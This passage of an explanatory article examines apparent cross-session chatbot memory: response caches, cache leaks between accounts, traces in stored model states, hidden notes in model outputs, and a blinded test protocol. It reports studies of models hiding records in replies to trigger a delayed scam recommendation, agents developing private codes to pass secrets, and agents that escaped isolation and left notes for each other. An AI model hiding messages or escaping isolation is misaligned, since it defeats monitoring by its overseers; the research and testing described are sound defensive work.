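HIT(k, u) ⇔ there is a stored entry i with uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. The cost is that the system finds fewer matches and has to run the model more often. The rule also leaves the gardener's own answers in her cache, so Monday's sentence could still come back to her on Thursday. Only a separate cache for each session would prevent that.

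A tester can check for a response cache by changing a detail that should change the answer. If she asks how long to run the pump for Otter and the reply still gives a time for Heron, the system may have returned a stored answer. She can then ask for a sentence containing a new random number, which no stored answer could include. A reply with that number must come from a fresh run of the model. Identical wording in two replies is weaker evidence of caching, since a model sampled with little randomness can also produce the same text twice.

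### Application caches that mix up accounts

The best-documented leak between ChatGPT accounts came from a cache outside the model. On 20 March 2023, some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company used Redis, a fast data store, to avoid consulting its main database for every request. The server kept a pool of open connections to Redis and reused each one for many users. The fault worked like this:

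1. The server sent a request for one user's data over a shared connection.
2. Something cancelled the request before the server had collected the response, which stayed behind in the connection.
3. The server used the connection for a second user and collected the first user's response.
4. If the response was the wrong type of data, the second user usually got an error. If it happened to be the right type, the server accepted it and displayed the first user's data.

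The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library. OpenAI had changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, which greatly increased cancelled requests and gave each connection a small chance of returning the wrong data. OpenAI said the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both users were active at about the same time.

The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the library with its maintainers, and added checks that data from the cache belonged to the user requesting it.

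This was a leak of private information, but the model did not remember or recognise anyone. The wrong titles appeared in the list beside the chat, which the website fills from account data. If a similar fault put a stranger's notes or messages into the model's context, its reply could look like a memory of the wrong person.

A more recent case involved AI-written text. On 2 and 3 December 2025, an AI call assistant from LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, showed 36 customers' data to 101 other users. The data included call summaries, call times and the other party's phone number, according to Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure* (2025). *Call data of 36 users on LG Uplus' AI call app leaked* (2025) reports that the company blamed a "cache configuration error". Here too, the app showed stored text to the wrong people, and the model did not cause the error.

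cside's *AI API security* (2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, describes unconfirmed reports that Claude's API returned answers to other people's prompts on 5 June 2026. Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors" on several models for about three hours but did not mention a leak. A fault in a shared cache or connection would fit the reports, but corrupted output from the model might too. The writer at noperator.dev also feared a leak from other users, but the text turned out to be Claude's own hidden context. Request logs from both accounts would settle such a case by showing whether the unexpected answer matched a real request from someone else.

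Faults of this kind are unlikely to explain the gardener's experience. They expose whatever data was left in the wrong place, so a leaked chat would most likely be about a stranger's tax return or holiday. If the chatbot repeatedly mentions her details, they are much more likely to come from her account or from text she supplied.

### Traces of deleted text

In one situation, stored states can carry information that is no longer in the text. In *MEMENTO*, a Microsoft study, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The system then deleted the block and its states to save memory, but kept the summary and its states. The model had computed the summary's states while it could still use the full block, so those states could hold more information about the block than the summary's words did.

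To test this, Kontonis and colleagues ran the same trained model, a version of Qwen3-8B, in two ways. In normal use, the model kept the original states of each summary. In the restart condition, it still wrote each summary with the block available, but the system then discarded all the states and recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model solved 66.1% in normal use and 50.8% after restarts. The version published at COLM 2026 gives the same scores.

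The first score comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only 8. Even so, the difference of 15.3 points is more than four times the standard error from random variation between attempts. This is strong evidence that the original states helped on these problems, although the experiment covered only one model and one set of problems.

In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues put a random five-digit passcode into a block of reasoning and trained a small neural network to read the digits from the states of later summaries. One of these summaries came after the system had hidden the block, so the model could not look back at the passcode while processing that summary. The network still identified 26.7% of the digits for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% for the 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 10% by chance. States from a summary before the passcode gave chance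 results, as expected.

These traces are faint. If the network's success on each digit were independent, it would get all five right about once in 740 attempts. This was also a separate network trained to find the digits, so the experiment does not show that the model itself could have stated the passcode.

Other work has found the same effect. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) cites several preprints in which later states kept earlier information after researchers had hidden or edited its source. In its own experiments, recomputing the states lowered accuracy on some questions about past facts by 20 to 41 points. *Memory as a cache* (2026) notes that hiding a passage's states does not put a standard model in the state it would have been in without reading the passage. To reach that state, the system has to recompute everything after the passage.

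An ordinary prompt cache does this automatically. Suppose Monday's prompt was "You help gardeners. My project is Heron. Answer briefly." On Thursday, the gardener removes the middle sentence. The stored states for "Answer briefly" might contain a trace of Heron, because the model computed them after reading the name. But the two prompts match only up to "You help gardeners", so the server computes "Answer briefly" again without the name. *KVEraser* (2026) states the general rule that if someone deletes tokens m to n from a prompt, the states of the first m − 1 tokens remain valid, but the deleted text has contaminated all the states after token n. An ordinary prompt cache reuses only the valid states.

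Some experimental caches reuse states even when the openings differ, but Gu and colleagues note that these caches do not exactly preserve the model's behaviour. The guarantee therefore applies only to caches that need the openings to match exactly. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Fireworks all told customers in 2024 that their prompt caches required an identical opening.

*Memento*, a blog post by Kontonis and colleagues, ends with the line "Your model remembers more than you think." Every effect in the study occurred while the model was producing a single response, so the results are not evidence of memory between chats. For the same effect to carry the name Heron into a new session, a provider would have to save the states that followed Monday's text, delete the text, and load those states into Thursday's chat. That would be real persistence, and unusually hard to detect, because the name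 would not appear in the text of Thursday's request.

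## Can a model leave hidden notes for its later sessions?

On Monday, the chatbot writes the gardener a two-page watering plan. On Thursday, with memory off, she pastes the plan into a new chat and asks for a shorter version. The reply calls the project Heron. She searches the plan for the name and any hint of it, such as a mention of birds, and finds nothing. The plan could still have carried the name, either in invisible characters or in a pattern of wording that the model produced on Monday and detected on Thursday.

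Salem and colleagues call this implicit memory, but other researchers use the term differently. *Memory for Large Language Models* uses it for the temporary computation inside a model, and *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) uses it for the knowledge in a model's weights. A claim that chatbots "have implicit memory" may therefore not be about hidden notes.

### Who carries the information?

A hidden note works only if someone gives the text back to a model. People often do this, such as when they ask a model to translate a model-written draft or summarise an email that a colleague's chatbot wrote. The person who brings the text back doesn't have to be the one who first received it, so a stranger who copied the gardener's plan from a forum might get a reply about Heron too.

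This case fits neither "the model remembered" nor "the user told it". To see why, split the typed text T into u, the words she writes herself, and a, the earlier model output that she pastes. With memory off and the weights fixed, Monday's session makes no difference once both parts are fixed:

p(R | u, a, S = s) = p(R | u, a, S = s′).

By that standard there is no persistence. But if only her own words stay fixed, the replies can differ, because the plan depends on what happened on Monday. She supplied the plan, but the model wrote it, and it contained a name she could not have read.

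A helper who has never heard of Heron could paste the plan into the second session and get the same reply, so hiding the answer from the person who runs that session does not rule out this explanation. The tester has to keep all of Monday's text out of the new chat.

Sometimes a tool carries information between sessions, as when a coding assistant opens a file from Monday's session on its own. The information persists through the file, whether or not the user could see it there.

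Salem and colleagues point out that a model can add to such a record but can't reliably delete from it, because it can't tell whether it has been given the latest version. If the gardener pastes Monday's plan instead of Wednesday's revision, Monday's note comes back with it.

### Notes that researchers induced

Salem and colleagues distinguish two forms of implicit memory: induced, where someone instructs or trains the model to show the behaviour, and organic, where the behaviour arises without such instructions or training. They demonstrated only the induced form and treat the organic one as a possibility for future models.

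In their main experiment, a model answered business questions while secretly tracking eight signs of financial trouble, such as a lost lawsuit or missed wages. It had to hide a record of the signs so far in each reply. When text containing a record came back, the model had to keep the old entries and add any new ones. Once all eight signs were present, it recommended an invented cryptocurrency. They wanted to show an attack that a test confined to one conversation would be unlikely to trigger.

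| How the model got the behaviour | Models tested | All eight entries correct when a record came back |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with no reasoning before the answer | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 | 27–31% |
| Instructions, with reasoning first | o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-oss-120b | 52–81% |
| Extra training | Six open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | 89–91% |

A reply counted as correct only if the model also judged the new text correctly, so the figures probably understate how well it copied the old entries. The small models had trained on examples from the same collection as the test, so their scores show what training can teach but are weak evidence of what a small model would do without that training. The trained models also handled ordinary requests almost exactly as well as before, so a user would not have noticed anything wrong.

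Errors build up when a text goes back and forth. If each return preserves the whole record with probability q, independently of the others, the record survives n returns with probability qⁿ. After five returns, this probability is 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35 for the best prompted model and 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62 for the best trained one. These are rough estimates, since a later text can restore a missing entry.

The record was also small. Eight yes-or-no entries have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to pick "Heron" from an agreed list of 256 names but not to spell it. Spelling out any five-letter name would take 24 entries, because there are 26⁵, or about 12 million, five-letter strings. Whatever the record's size, the session that reads the note needs the same scheme as the one that wrote it. In these experiments, both sessions got the scheme from their instructions or training.

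The simple version of the record used invisible characters. Stripping out those characters or having another model paraphrase the text removed the record completely. Salem and colleagues then tried a version that put the information into the content of the reply. Across 100 texts, a judge that knew what to look for read the full record correctly in 98% before paraphrasing and 95% after.

That result comes from texts where GPT-5.2 was given the finished record and only had to express it. When it also had to work out the record, as in the main experiment, it got everything right only 18% of the time. So GPT-5.2 had trouble writing durable notes, and the ones it could write easily were also easy to remove. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, though, and newer models may find durable notes easier to write.

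### Leaks that nobody planned

A text can also carry information that nobody meant to put in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but when the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds an old stringed instrument, tightens its strings and draws a bow across them.

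Holtzman and West measured such leaks with a forced-choice test. A model read two stories written with different secrets and had to say which one went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tended to pick the first story whatever it contained. In the table, the same model wrote and judged the stories.

| Model | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid anything associated with it |
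|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A score far below 50% also reveals the word, because a reader could reverse the choices. For example, when told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. When Sonnet had a word to hide, it set at least 10 of 15 stories in lighthouses, but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

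Each score comes from about 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories in different pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 420 independent comparisons would be. The effect also appeared with a second set of words, drawn at random from common nouns, where Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored between 60% and 70%. It did not depend on a code that only the writing model could read, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did.

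Choosing between two stories is much easier than naming the secret word without any options. With up to 20 guesses per story, the models named the exact secret in 45 of 210 attempts. The amount leaked also depends on the kind of text. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets, and results for most models' five-paragraph essays were close to chance. A watering plan gives its writer fewer choices than a story does, so it would probably leak less.

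Suppose the gardener had asked on Monday for a bedtime story instead, in the same chat where she named her project "Heron". The model might well have put a tall grey bird in a pond. If she pasted that story on Thursday and asked what her project was called, the model could reasonably guess "Heron", even though a search of the story for that word would find nothing.

### A message written in symbols

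Some people who restore chatbot personas from saved text also share strings of emoji and alchemical signs, supposedly written by one AI for another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez checked one of these messages by asking several models to translate it, telling them only that it was meant for an AI.

ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave loosely similar readings of the message, about reflection, connection and breaking free of restrictions. Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 denied that it meant anything in several attempts. Lopez concluded that the symbols did communicate something but that "the fidelity is rather poor".

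The partial agreement doesn't require a shared code, since a picture of a chain next to a cross suggests freedom to almost anyone. Lopez tried only one message, had to repeat some of the translations after leaving out a few symbols, and had no plain-language original to compare them with. The translations contain moods and slogans, but nothing like a project name or a brother with spare clamps. A warm response to such a string from a fresh model therefore doesn't show that the model can read private details from it.

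### Do current models do this unprompted?

Salem and colleagues suggest that models might begin to leave notes in their output if this helped with long tasks, for example by keeping successive revisions consistent. Two sets of findings from later in 2026 are relevant to this suggestion.

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a repeated game in which one agent knew a secret and was told not to disclose it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the second agent identified the secret 98.8% of the time by the end, compared with 25% by chance, even though nobody had given the agents a code. They had used feedback from earlier rounds to develop private meanings for ordinary-looking messages.

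Without its record of those rounds, however, the second agent scored only 26.2% on the same messages. A new chat normally starts without such a record, so a convention formed in one chat would usually be unreadable in a later one. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, though, a reader with no history still got 13 of 16 right. The game also rewarded both agents when the secret got through, and an ordinary chat has no such reward.

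The other findings come from a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which agents being tested broke out of their isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note in an external system, usually as a form of memory, and others found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

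This is good evidence that recent models will write notes for later use without being asked. But the agents left the notes in shared storage that other agents could open, so this is another case of the system storing notes in files. It is not evidence about whether models hide signals in text that a user receives and pastes back.

Anthropic reported that monitoring of its own models had found no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion". That finding might cover a deliberate scheme of hidden notes, but only if the monitoring could recognise one. None of these reports describes a chatbot hiding a note in someone's document and reading it back in a new chat. So a clue the gardener overlooked is a much more likely explanation than a code.

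### Testing a pasted text

She can test the plan directly by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Salem and colleagues propose one such change, swapping in text from another model to see whether the behaviour changes. Together with cleaning and paraphrasing, this gives four versions to send:

1. The plan as it is. She should copy it from the original chat or file, since retyping it or taking it from a scan would lose any invisible characters.
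2. A cleaned copy, with all non-printing characters removed.
3. A paraphrase of the cleaned copy, by a person or a model that has never seen the name.
4. A plan for the same kind of garden by a different company's model, again without the name in its context.

Each version goes into new chats with memory off, followed by the same question, "What is my project called?" She repeats this many times and records how often the reply contains "Heron". If r stands for that share, the result for the original plan breaks down into steps:

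r(original) = [r(original) − r(cleaned)] + [r(cleaned) − r(paraphrased)] + [r(paraphrased) − r(replaced)] + r(replaced).

Each bracket is the recall lost at one step, and the last term is the recall that remains when the chat contains none of Monday's text.

| Comparison | If recall falls | If recall stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original and cleaned | Something that cleaning removed carried the name, most likely invisible characters | Invisible characters were not needed, but wording or content may carry the name |
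| Cleaned and paraphrased | The exact wording or layout mattered, or the paraphrase lost a visible clue | The exact wording was not needed, but the content may carry the name |
| Paraphrased and replaced | Something in the content of Monday's plan mattered, whether anyone could see it or not | Monday's plan was not needed, so the question, the subject, a default guess or the product is the place to look |

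Suppose recall for the four versions is 90%, 88%, 85% and 4% (invented figures). Almost all the recall disappears at the last step, so the name came from the plan's content. She rereads the plan and notices an instruction to run the hose behind "the long-legged statue by the pond", which she had missed because she was looking for mentions of birds. If she deletes that phrase from the original and recall drops to 4%, she has found the source.

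Cleaning gives the clearest result of the three, but finding invisible characters doesn't prove there was a note. Many have legitimate uses in formatting, so Salem and colleagues warn that removing all of them can damage a text. The website or app may also have stripped them before the text reached the model, in which case the model received identical text in the first two versions.

Paraphrasing tests are harder to interpret. If recall survives, the paraphrase may have preserved the signal. Zhou and May (*Conceptual Steganography*, 2026) found that signals based on ideas survived better than ones based on keywords, although a paraphraser that knew the strategy could remove much of the information. If recall falls, the paraphrase may have changed the facts. When Dineen and colleagues had their agents' final messages rewritten, accuracy dropped from 98.8% to 45%, but they judged that only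 28 of the 160 rewrites kept the facts of an accurate original. Even among those 28, correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so wording did matter in that experiment. A tester needs to check that the paraphrase kept the facts before attributing a drop in recall to the loss of a hidden code.

Replacement changes the most at once, including the facts, the style and any hidden mark, so it can show that Monday's text was necessary but not which part of it was. A more informative test swaps in a second plan by the same model, from a session in which the project was called Otter. If the model says "Otter" whenever the Otter plan is in the chat, the text carries the name. Dineen and colleagues did this with messages written for a different secret, and the reader followed the substitute in all 160 decisions.

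It also helps to show the original plan to another company's model, or to a friend. If they guess "Heron" too, the simplest explanation is an ordinary association, as with the stories that Opus read better than their author. Another model might also guess "Heron" because it happens to understand a hidden note, but it would be strange if a friend could read the note too.

The plan could still contain information even if recall is low in every version. GPT-5.4 matched its own stories to the wrong words more often than expected by chance, so the stories contained a signal that the reader misused. These tests measure what a model can recover from a text when asked a particular question, and a different reader might recover more, as might the same reader with a better question.

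## How is a controlled, blinded test of cross-session memory built?

An experiment can settle more than the checks described so far, which work backwards from a surprising reply, because the tester decides what the earlier session contains and who knows about it. The tester plants a randomly chosen item, such as a project name, in one session and asks for it in a later one. A blind operator, a person or script given neither the item nor the test condition, runs the later session. Two older cases show why the operator should be blind. In both, people supplied the answers themselves without realising it.

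### When the questioner supplies the answer

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his foot. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested the horse on each kind of question, sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes with one who did not.

| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
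|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Find a written word among several | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

For the sums, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Mr von Osten, each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither of them knew the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer. Hans usually got those right, so tiredness could not explain his failures.

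Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse answered correctly in 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. Questioners made this movement involuntarily, and people who watched Pfungst at work without knowing about the cue never noticed it.

In one test, structured like a test of chatbot memory, someone told Hans a number or a day of the week while the questioner was away, and the questioner then came back and asked for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right, and one of those answers was 3, a number he tended to give whatever the question. In another test, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates. His keeper was standing nearby and later said he happened to know those four. Keeping the answer from the questioner was not enough while someone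 else in view knew it.

The other case is facilitated communication, in which a helper called a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone with a disability so that the person can point or type. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, several prosecutions in the United States involved accusations of sexual abuse typed this way, so it was important to know whether the disabled person or the facilitator had written them.

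Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested facilitated communication (FC) in 1993 with 12 people with autism and 9 facilitators at a centre in New York State. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, describes the design. A screen kept the facilitators from seeing the participants' pictures. In some trials only the participant saw a picture. In others the facilitator also saw one, either the same or different. Judges who did not know the method scored 180 trials and found no clear correct response to the participant's own picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture.

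The researchers had expected to confirm that the typing was genuine and chosen participants who seemed especially good at it. Defenders of the method objected that people with autism may struggle to find words under pressure. That might explain wrong answers, but it doesn't explain why participants typed the names of pictures that only their facilitators had seen.

An operator's knowledge can affect a chatbot's reply only through what the operator types, and a fixed script controls that completely. This makes the tester's job easier than Pfungst's, because the horse he studied, Clever Hans, could see its questioners' head movements.

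### The protocol

1. Write down the claim, the number of runs and the scoring rule. The claim might be "With memory on, the chatbot can name a project that the user named in another chat the day before." The rule might count a reply as correct if the first name in it matches the item, ignoring capital letters. It should also cover refusals, errors and replies that list several names. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, kept such a plan under version control while studying an AI agent that seemed to lose its persona. He dated every addition and left failed predictions in place.

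2. Write the scripts for both sessions before anyone draws the item, so that the wording cannot hint at it. A suitable question is "What did I name my watering project? If you aren't sure, give your best guess." The request for a guess discourages a stock reply about having no memory.

3. Let a computer draw a new item for each run, and record it where neither the operator nor the chatbot can see it. Check that it does not already appear in the account.

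4. Run the earlier session from its script. A computer should decide at random which accounts receive the item and which get a sham session, which is identical except that the item never appears. In a sham, the computer still draws an item, but nobody types it. An ordinary sentence of similar length takes its place.

5. Wait for the same length of time in every condition. The delay must be long enough for the product to store the information.

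6. Have the blind operator open a new chat and send the script for the later session. A program is the best operator because it can't react to an answer. A person should paste the question, save the reply and close the chat.

7. Save the complete request if the tester has access to it. Otherwise, save the whole chat, the settings, the model name and any visible signs that the product retrieved something.

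8. Shuffle the replies, remove anything that reveals the condition, and have a program or a blind scorer mark them.

The question in step 2 has to be direct because models do not always mention information they have. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave AI agents invented identities, including the name of a "parent" agent from which each one descended. The agents gave the parent's name in all 48 answers when asked for it directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from.

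Scoring is also easy to get wrong. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a trial of a memory and identity test in which later corrections to the scoring program changed the verdict on 69 of 384 replies. Of these, 48 were among the trial's 64 answers to questions about an earlier session. One cause was that the program had mishandled replies beginning "We agreed". A tester should therefore try the scoring rule on practice replies first.

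People or other models scoring the same text can disagree. Zhao and Zhao had two models grade identical replies, and Claude Opus 5 gave scores that averaged 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's. He and Yu reduce the opportunity for bias by splitting the job. One program extracts what the reply claims without having the correct answer, and a separate program then compares the claim with that answer. A person can do the same by writing down which name each reply gives before opening the list of items.

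### Choosing the item

"Heron" would be a poor item. The gardener chose it herself, and the model may suggest it to many people with ponds. A random draw removes this problem. Suppose the computer chooses one of m names with equal probability, and let qᵢ be the chance that the later reply gives name i when no information has carried over. The chance of a correct answer is

(1/m) · q₁ + (1/m) · q₂ + … + (1/m) · qₘ = (q₁ + … + qₘ)/m ≤ 1/m.

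The inequality holds because the scoring rule accepts only one name per reply, so the q values cannot add up to more than 1. A model that always answers "Heron" is right only when the computer draws Heron. The inequality's limit is the chance floor for the best possible guesser.

He and Yu prove the same result for invented life histories. They write two histories with the same public profile (age, home region and job) but different private details. A model that receives only the profile cannot tell the two histories apart, so on questions whose correct answers differ between them, it can be right at most half the time on average.

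The model must also be unable to get the answer from the rest of its context. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes measuring persistence by comparing an agent's statements about its identity and goal before and after a break between sessions. An agent without long-term memory starts the new session from the same profile, so its second statement may largely match the first even though it remembers nothing. Testing recall of a random name that isn't in the profile avoids this problem.

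Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, used markers of this kind to study what happens to prompts inside programs that run models on a user's own computer. For each request they generated a new code with 122 random bits, enough to make an accidental match practically impossible. They confirmed that the code was absent from the place they would search, recorded it before the run, and later counted only exact matches.

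Such a code suits a search of computer memory, but a chatbot's memory feature might not save a long string of letters and digits. Two ordinary words, such as "Copper Walrus", make a more natural project name. Five dice can select one of 6⁵ = 7,776 words from a numbered list, so two words give about 60 million combinations. The item should not look like a password. In an early version of their test, He and Yu used verification credentials, which triggered the models' safety rules, and they later switched to harmless nicknames.

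### What a request log can reveal

Fraile Navarro's study illustrates why step 7 matters. In February 2026, an always-on assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else. It had just processed a series of automatic checks, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that these had gradually displaced the persona. But in 46 tests with the persona text always in place, including an exact replay of the incident, the failure never occurred.

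The software around the model caused the failure by supplying the persona text when a session started but leaving it out when the session resumed. Fraile Navarro confirmed this with a logging proxy, a program that copies each request on its way to the API. The first request in his test had a system prompt of 44,654 characters. The next had only 27,478, although all 21 earlier messages were still there. When he reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the persona text again every time.

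Nobody could have seen the missing text by reading the chat. In a memory test, testers can likewise use a log to tell whether the model failed to give the name because the product left out the stored note or because the model did not use it.

### The four conditions

A single run with a planted item cannot separate the product's contribution from the user's, so the design below uses four conditions, each with its own newly drawn items.

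| Condition | Earlier session | Account for the later session | Who types in the later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Item planted | Same | Blind operator with the script |
| B | Sham, with no item given | Same | Blind operator with the script |
| C | Item planted | Different | Blind operator with the script |
| D | Item planted | Same | Original user, chatting freely |

Comparing A with B tests whether the item persists through the account, because the only planned difference is whether the item was ever there. A higher score in A means that it persisted. There are 60 million possible names, so B should score zero. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a mistake, such as someone typing the item by accident.

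Shams matter more when the claim is about something vague, such as a mystical personality that the model might produce anyway. The tester can also pick one of several personalities at random and check whether that one returns.

Comparing C with B tests whether the item leaks beyond the account. The account in C should have had its own sham session, so that its history resembles the one in B. If C scores higher, the item may have leaked through a shared response cache, a fault that mixed up accounts or, much later, training on chats. Piper used a similar control when a friend ran her authorship test on his own computer.

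Comparing D with A shows the net effect of letting the user talk. She may raise the score by typing the name or hinting at it. She may also raise it through real memory, if she mentions past work and the product searches old chats as a result. Or she may talk about something else and never bring up the name. Only an audit of her messages can separate these effects.

The tester should also repeat A with every memory setting off, and again through a bare API. The later API request contains only the scripted question, with no earlier messages, memory tool or reference to a conversation stored on the server. Repeating D with memory off is also worthwhile, because many people report impossible memories in this situation.

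### A worked example

Suppose a tester completes 50 runs in each condition. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Memory setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: item planted, same account, script | On | 43 (86%) |
| B: sham, same account, script | On | 0 |
| C: item planted, different account, script | On | 0 |
| D: item planted, same account, user chats freely | On | 48 (96%) |
| A repeated | Off | 0 |
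| A repeated through a bare API | None | 0 |
| D repeated | Off | 41 (82%) |

The difference between A and B is 86 percentage points, so the name carried over through the account. The difference disappears when the tester turns memory off, which suggests that the memory feature causes it. C shows no sign of leakage to other accounts, although 50 runs could miss a rare fault.

With memory on, letting the user talk raises the score by only 10 points, from 86% to 96%, because the memory feature had already supplied the name in most runs and left her little room to add anything. With memory off, her free conversation raises the score from 0 to 82%. The tester reads those 41 successful chats and finds that she typed "Copper Walrus" first in 36 of them and gave hints, such as "the one with tusks", in the other five.

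Someone who ran only D would have seen 96% with memory on and 82% with it off, and might have reported that the chatbot remembers even when its memory is off. The scripted runs rule out that explanation for most of her successes.

### What can spoil the result

An operator can learn the item by accident. Many chatbots list old chats beside the new one, and a title such as "Copper Walrus drip lines" reveals the item. File names and messages from the person who ran the earlier session can also reveal it. Having a program send the question avoids this. If a person has to send it, the tester should hide the list and afterwards ask the operator to guess the item and the condition. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, the blinding failed.

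As a further check, the tester can tell the operator a false item in a few extra runs, just as researchers in the facilitated communication trials showed the facilitator a different picture from the one the communicator saw. If the chatbot then names the false item, the operator must have supplied it.

Small changes to a script can also create a false difference between conditions. In an experiment with eight invented identities, Zhao and Zhao asked agents to describe themselves in four sentences. None of the eight answers contained all three identifying details the researchers were looking for. When the request named those details, seven of the eight did, although the agents had the same stored information both times. If a tester improved the question after finishing the sham sessions, the effect of the new wording could be mistaken for memory.

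A reused account can also spoil a test, because it may still hold last week's project name and notes that the user is "testing whether the chatbot remembers", even after the tester deletes the old chats. Zhao and Zhao gave each agent fresh storage at the start of a run, but then asked 32 questions in a fixed order without resetting it, and some of those questions deliberately changed the stored identity. In a follow-up, they reset the storage before every answer. For a consumer chatbot, a new account for each run is safest, though a tester with few accounts can use a different project and a new name each time.

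The company may update the model between sessions. If a tester runs all of A one week and all of B the next, they could mistake the effect of an update for a change in memory. Fraile Navarro avoided updates by using one dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 throughout. Users of a consumer app often can't choose an exact version, so they should run trials of all the conditions in random order, as Gu and colleagues did in their timing audits of caches. An update will then affect all the conditions to a similar extent.

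A delay can also be too short, especially if the product writes its notes only once a day. The tester can try delays of an hour, a day and three days with memory on, then use the shortest one that works reliably, plus some extra time.

### Positive controls

Any of these failures can produce a score of zero, so a zero means little until the tester has shown that the same procedure can detect known memory. This check is called a positive control. Pfungst had one in every series, since Hans's 98% success with informed questioners showed that the horse was willing and able to tap.

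For a chatbot, the main positive control is condition A with a memory feature switched on. If the chatbot produces the name in 86% of those runs and in none of the runs with memory off, the zero is evidence that it didn't remember the name across sessions. If it produces the name in only 10% of runs with memory on, the test is too weak, because 20 independent runs would all miss the name with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

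If the positive control fails, the tester can locate the problem with a simpler one. The tester puts the sentence "The user's watering project is called Copper Walrus" directly into the context and asks the scripted question. If the model answers correctly, the question works, and the product probably did not store or retrieve the name. If the model answers incorrectly, the question or the scoring rule needs to be revised.

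Zhao and Zhao made a similar comparison while developing their test. Agents scored 11.3% without any identity information and 94.0% when that information was repeated in the context, so the questions could detect the difference. The researchers later changed the questions and acknowledge that they have not measured how agents score on the final set without that information.

A positive control also validates a test only for the route it uses. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI trained models on records containing planted secrets. The models could reproduce a secret when it was in the input yet fail to recall it once the researchers removed it, even after many repetitions in training. Recall could become reliable when training required the models to predict the secret from the surrounding text. A tester who plants a name and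 later finds no trace of it in a new model has tested only one way of presenting the name, and the model may still have learned other things from the chat. A successful test of the memory feature doesn't show that the tester could detect learning from training, because that feature puts the name back into the context.

### Two published proposals

There are two recent proposals for testing whether an AI system keeps its identity over time. Natangelo's Narrative Continuity Test, discussed earlier for its strict standard of identity, is a set of concepts with no procedure or passing score. The Situated Identity Test, by He and Yu, is a working experiment, but its main run has not yet taken place. The table compares their controls with those of the protocol above.

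| Control | Narrative Continuity Test | Situated Identity Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between sessions | Required, with the length left open | Yes, the test program clears the conversation |
| No answer in the later question | Required in part | Yes |
| Comparison without memory | Not specified | Yes, with no history or only a public profile |
| Sham session | Not specified | Partly, through a matched history with different details |
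| Different user account | Not specified | No |
| Blind operator | Not specified | Yes, a program sends fixed questions |
| Blind scoring | Not specified | Yes, though people have not yet checked it |
| Positive control | Not specified | Yes, the model receives the relevant records directly |
| User chatting freely | Not specified | No |

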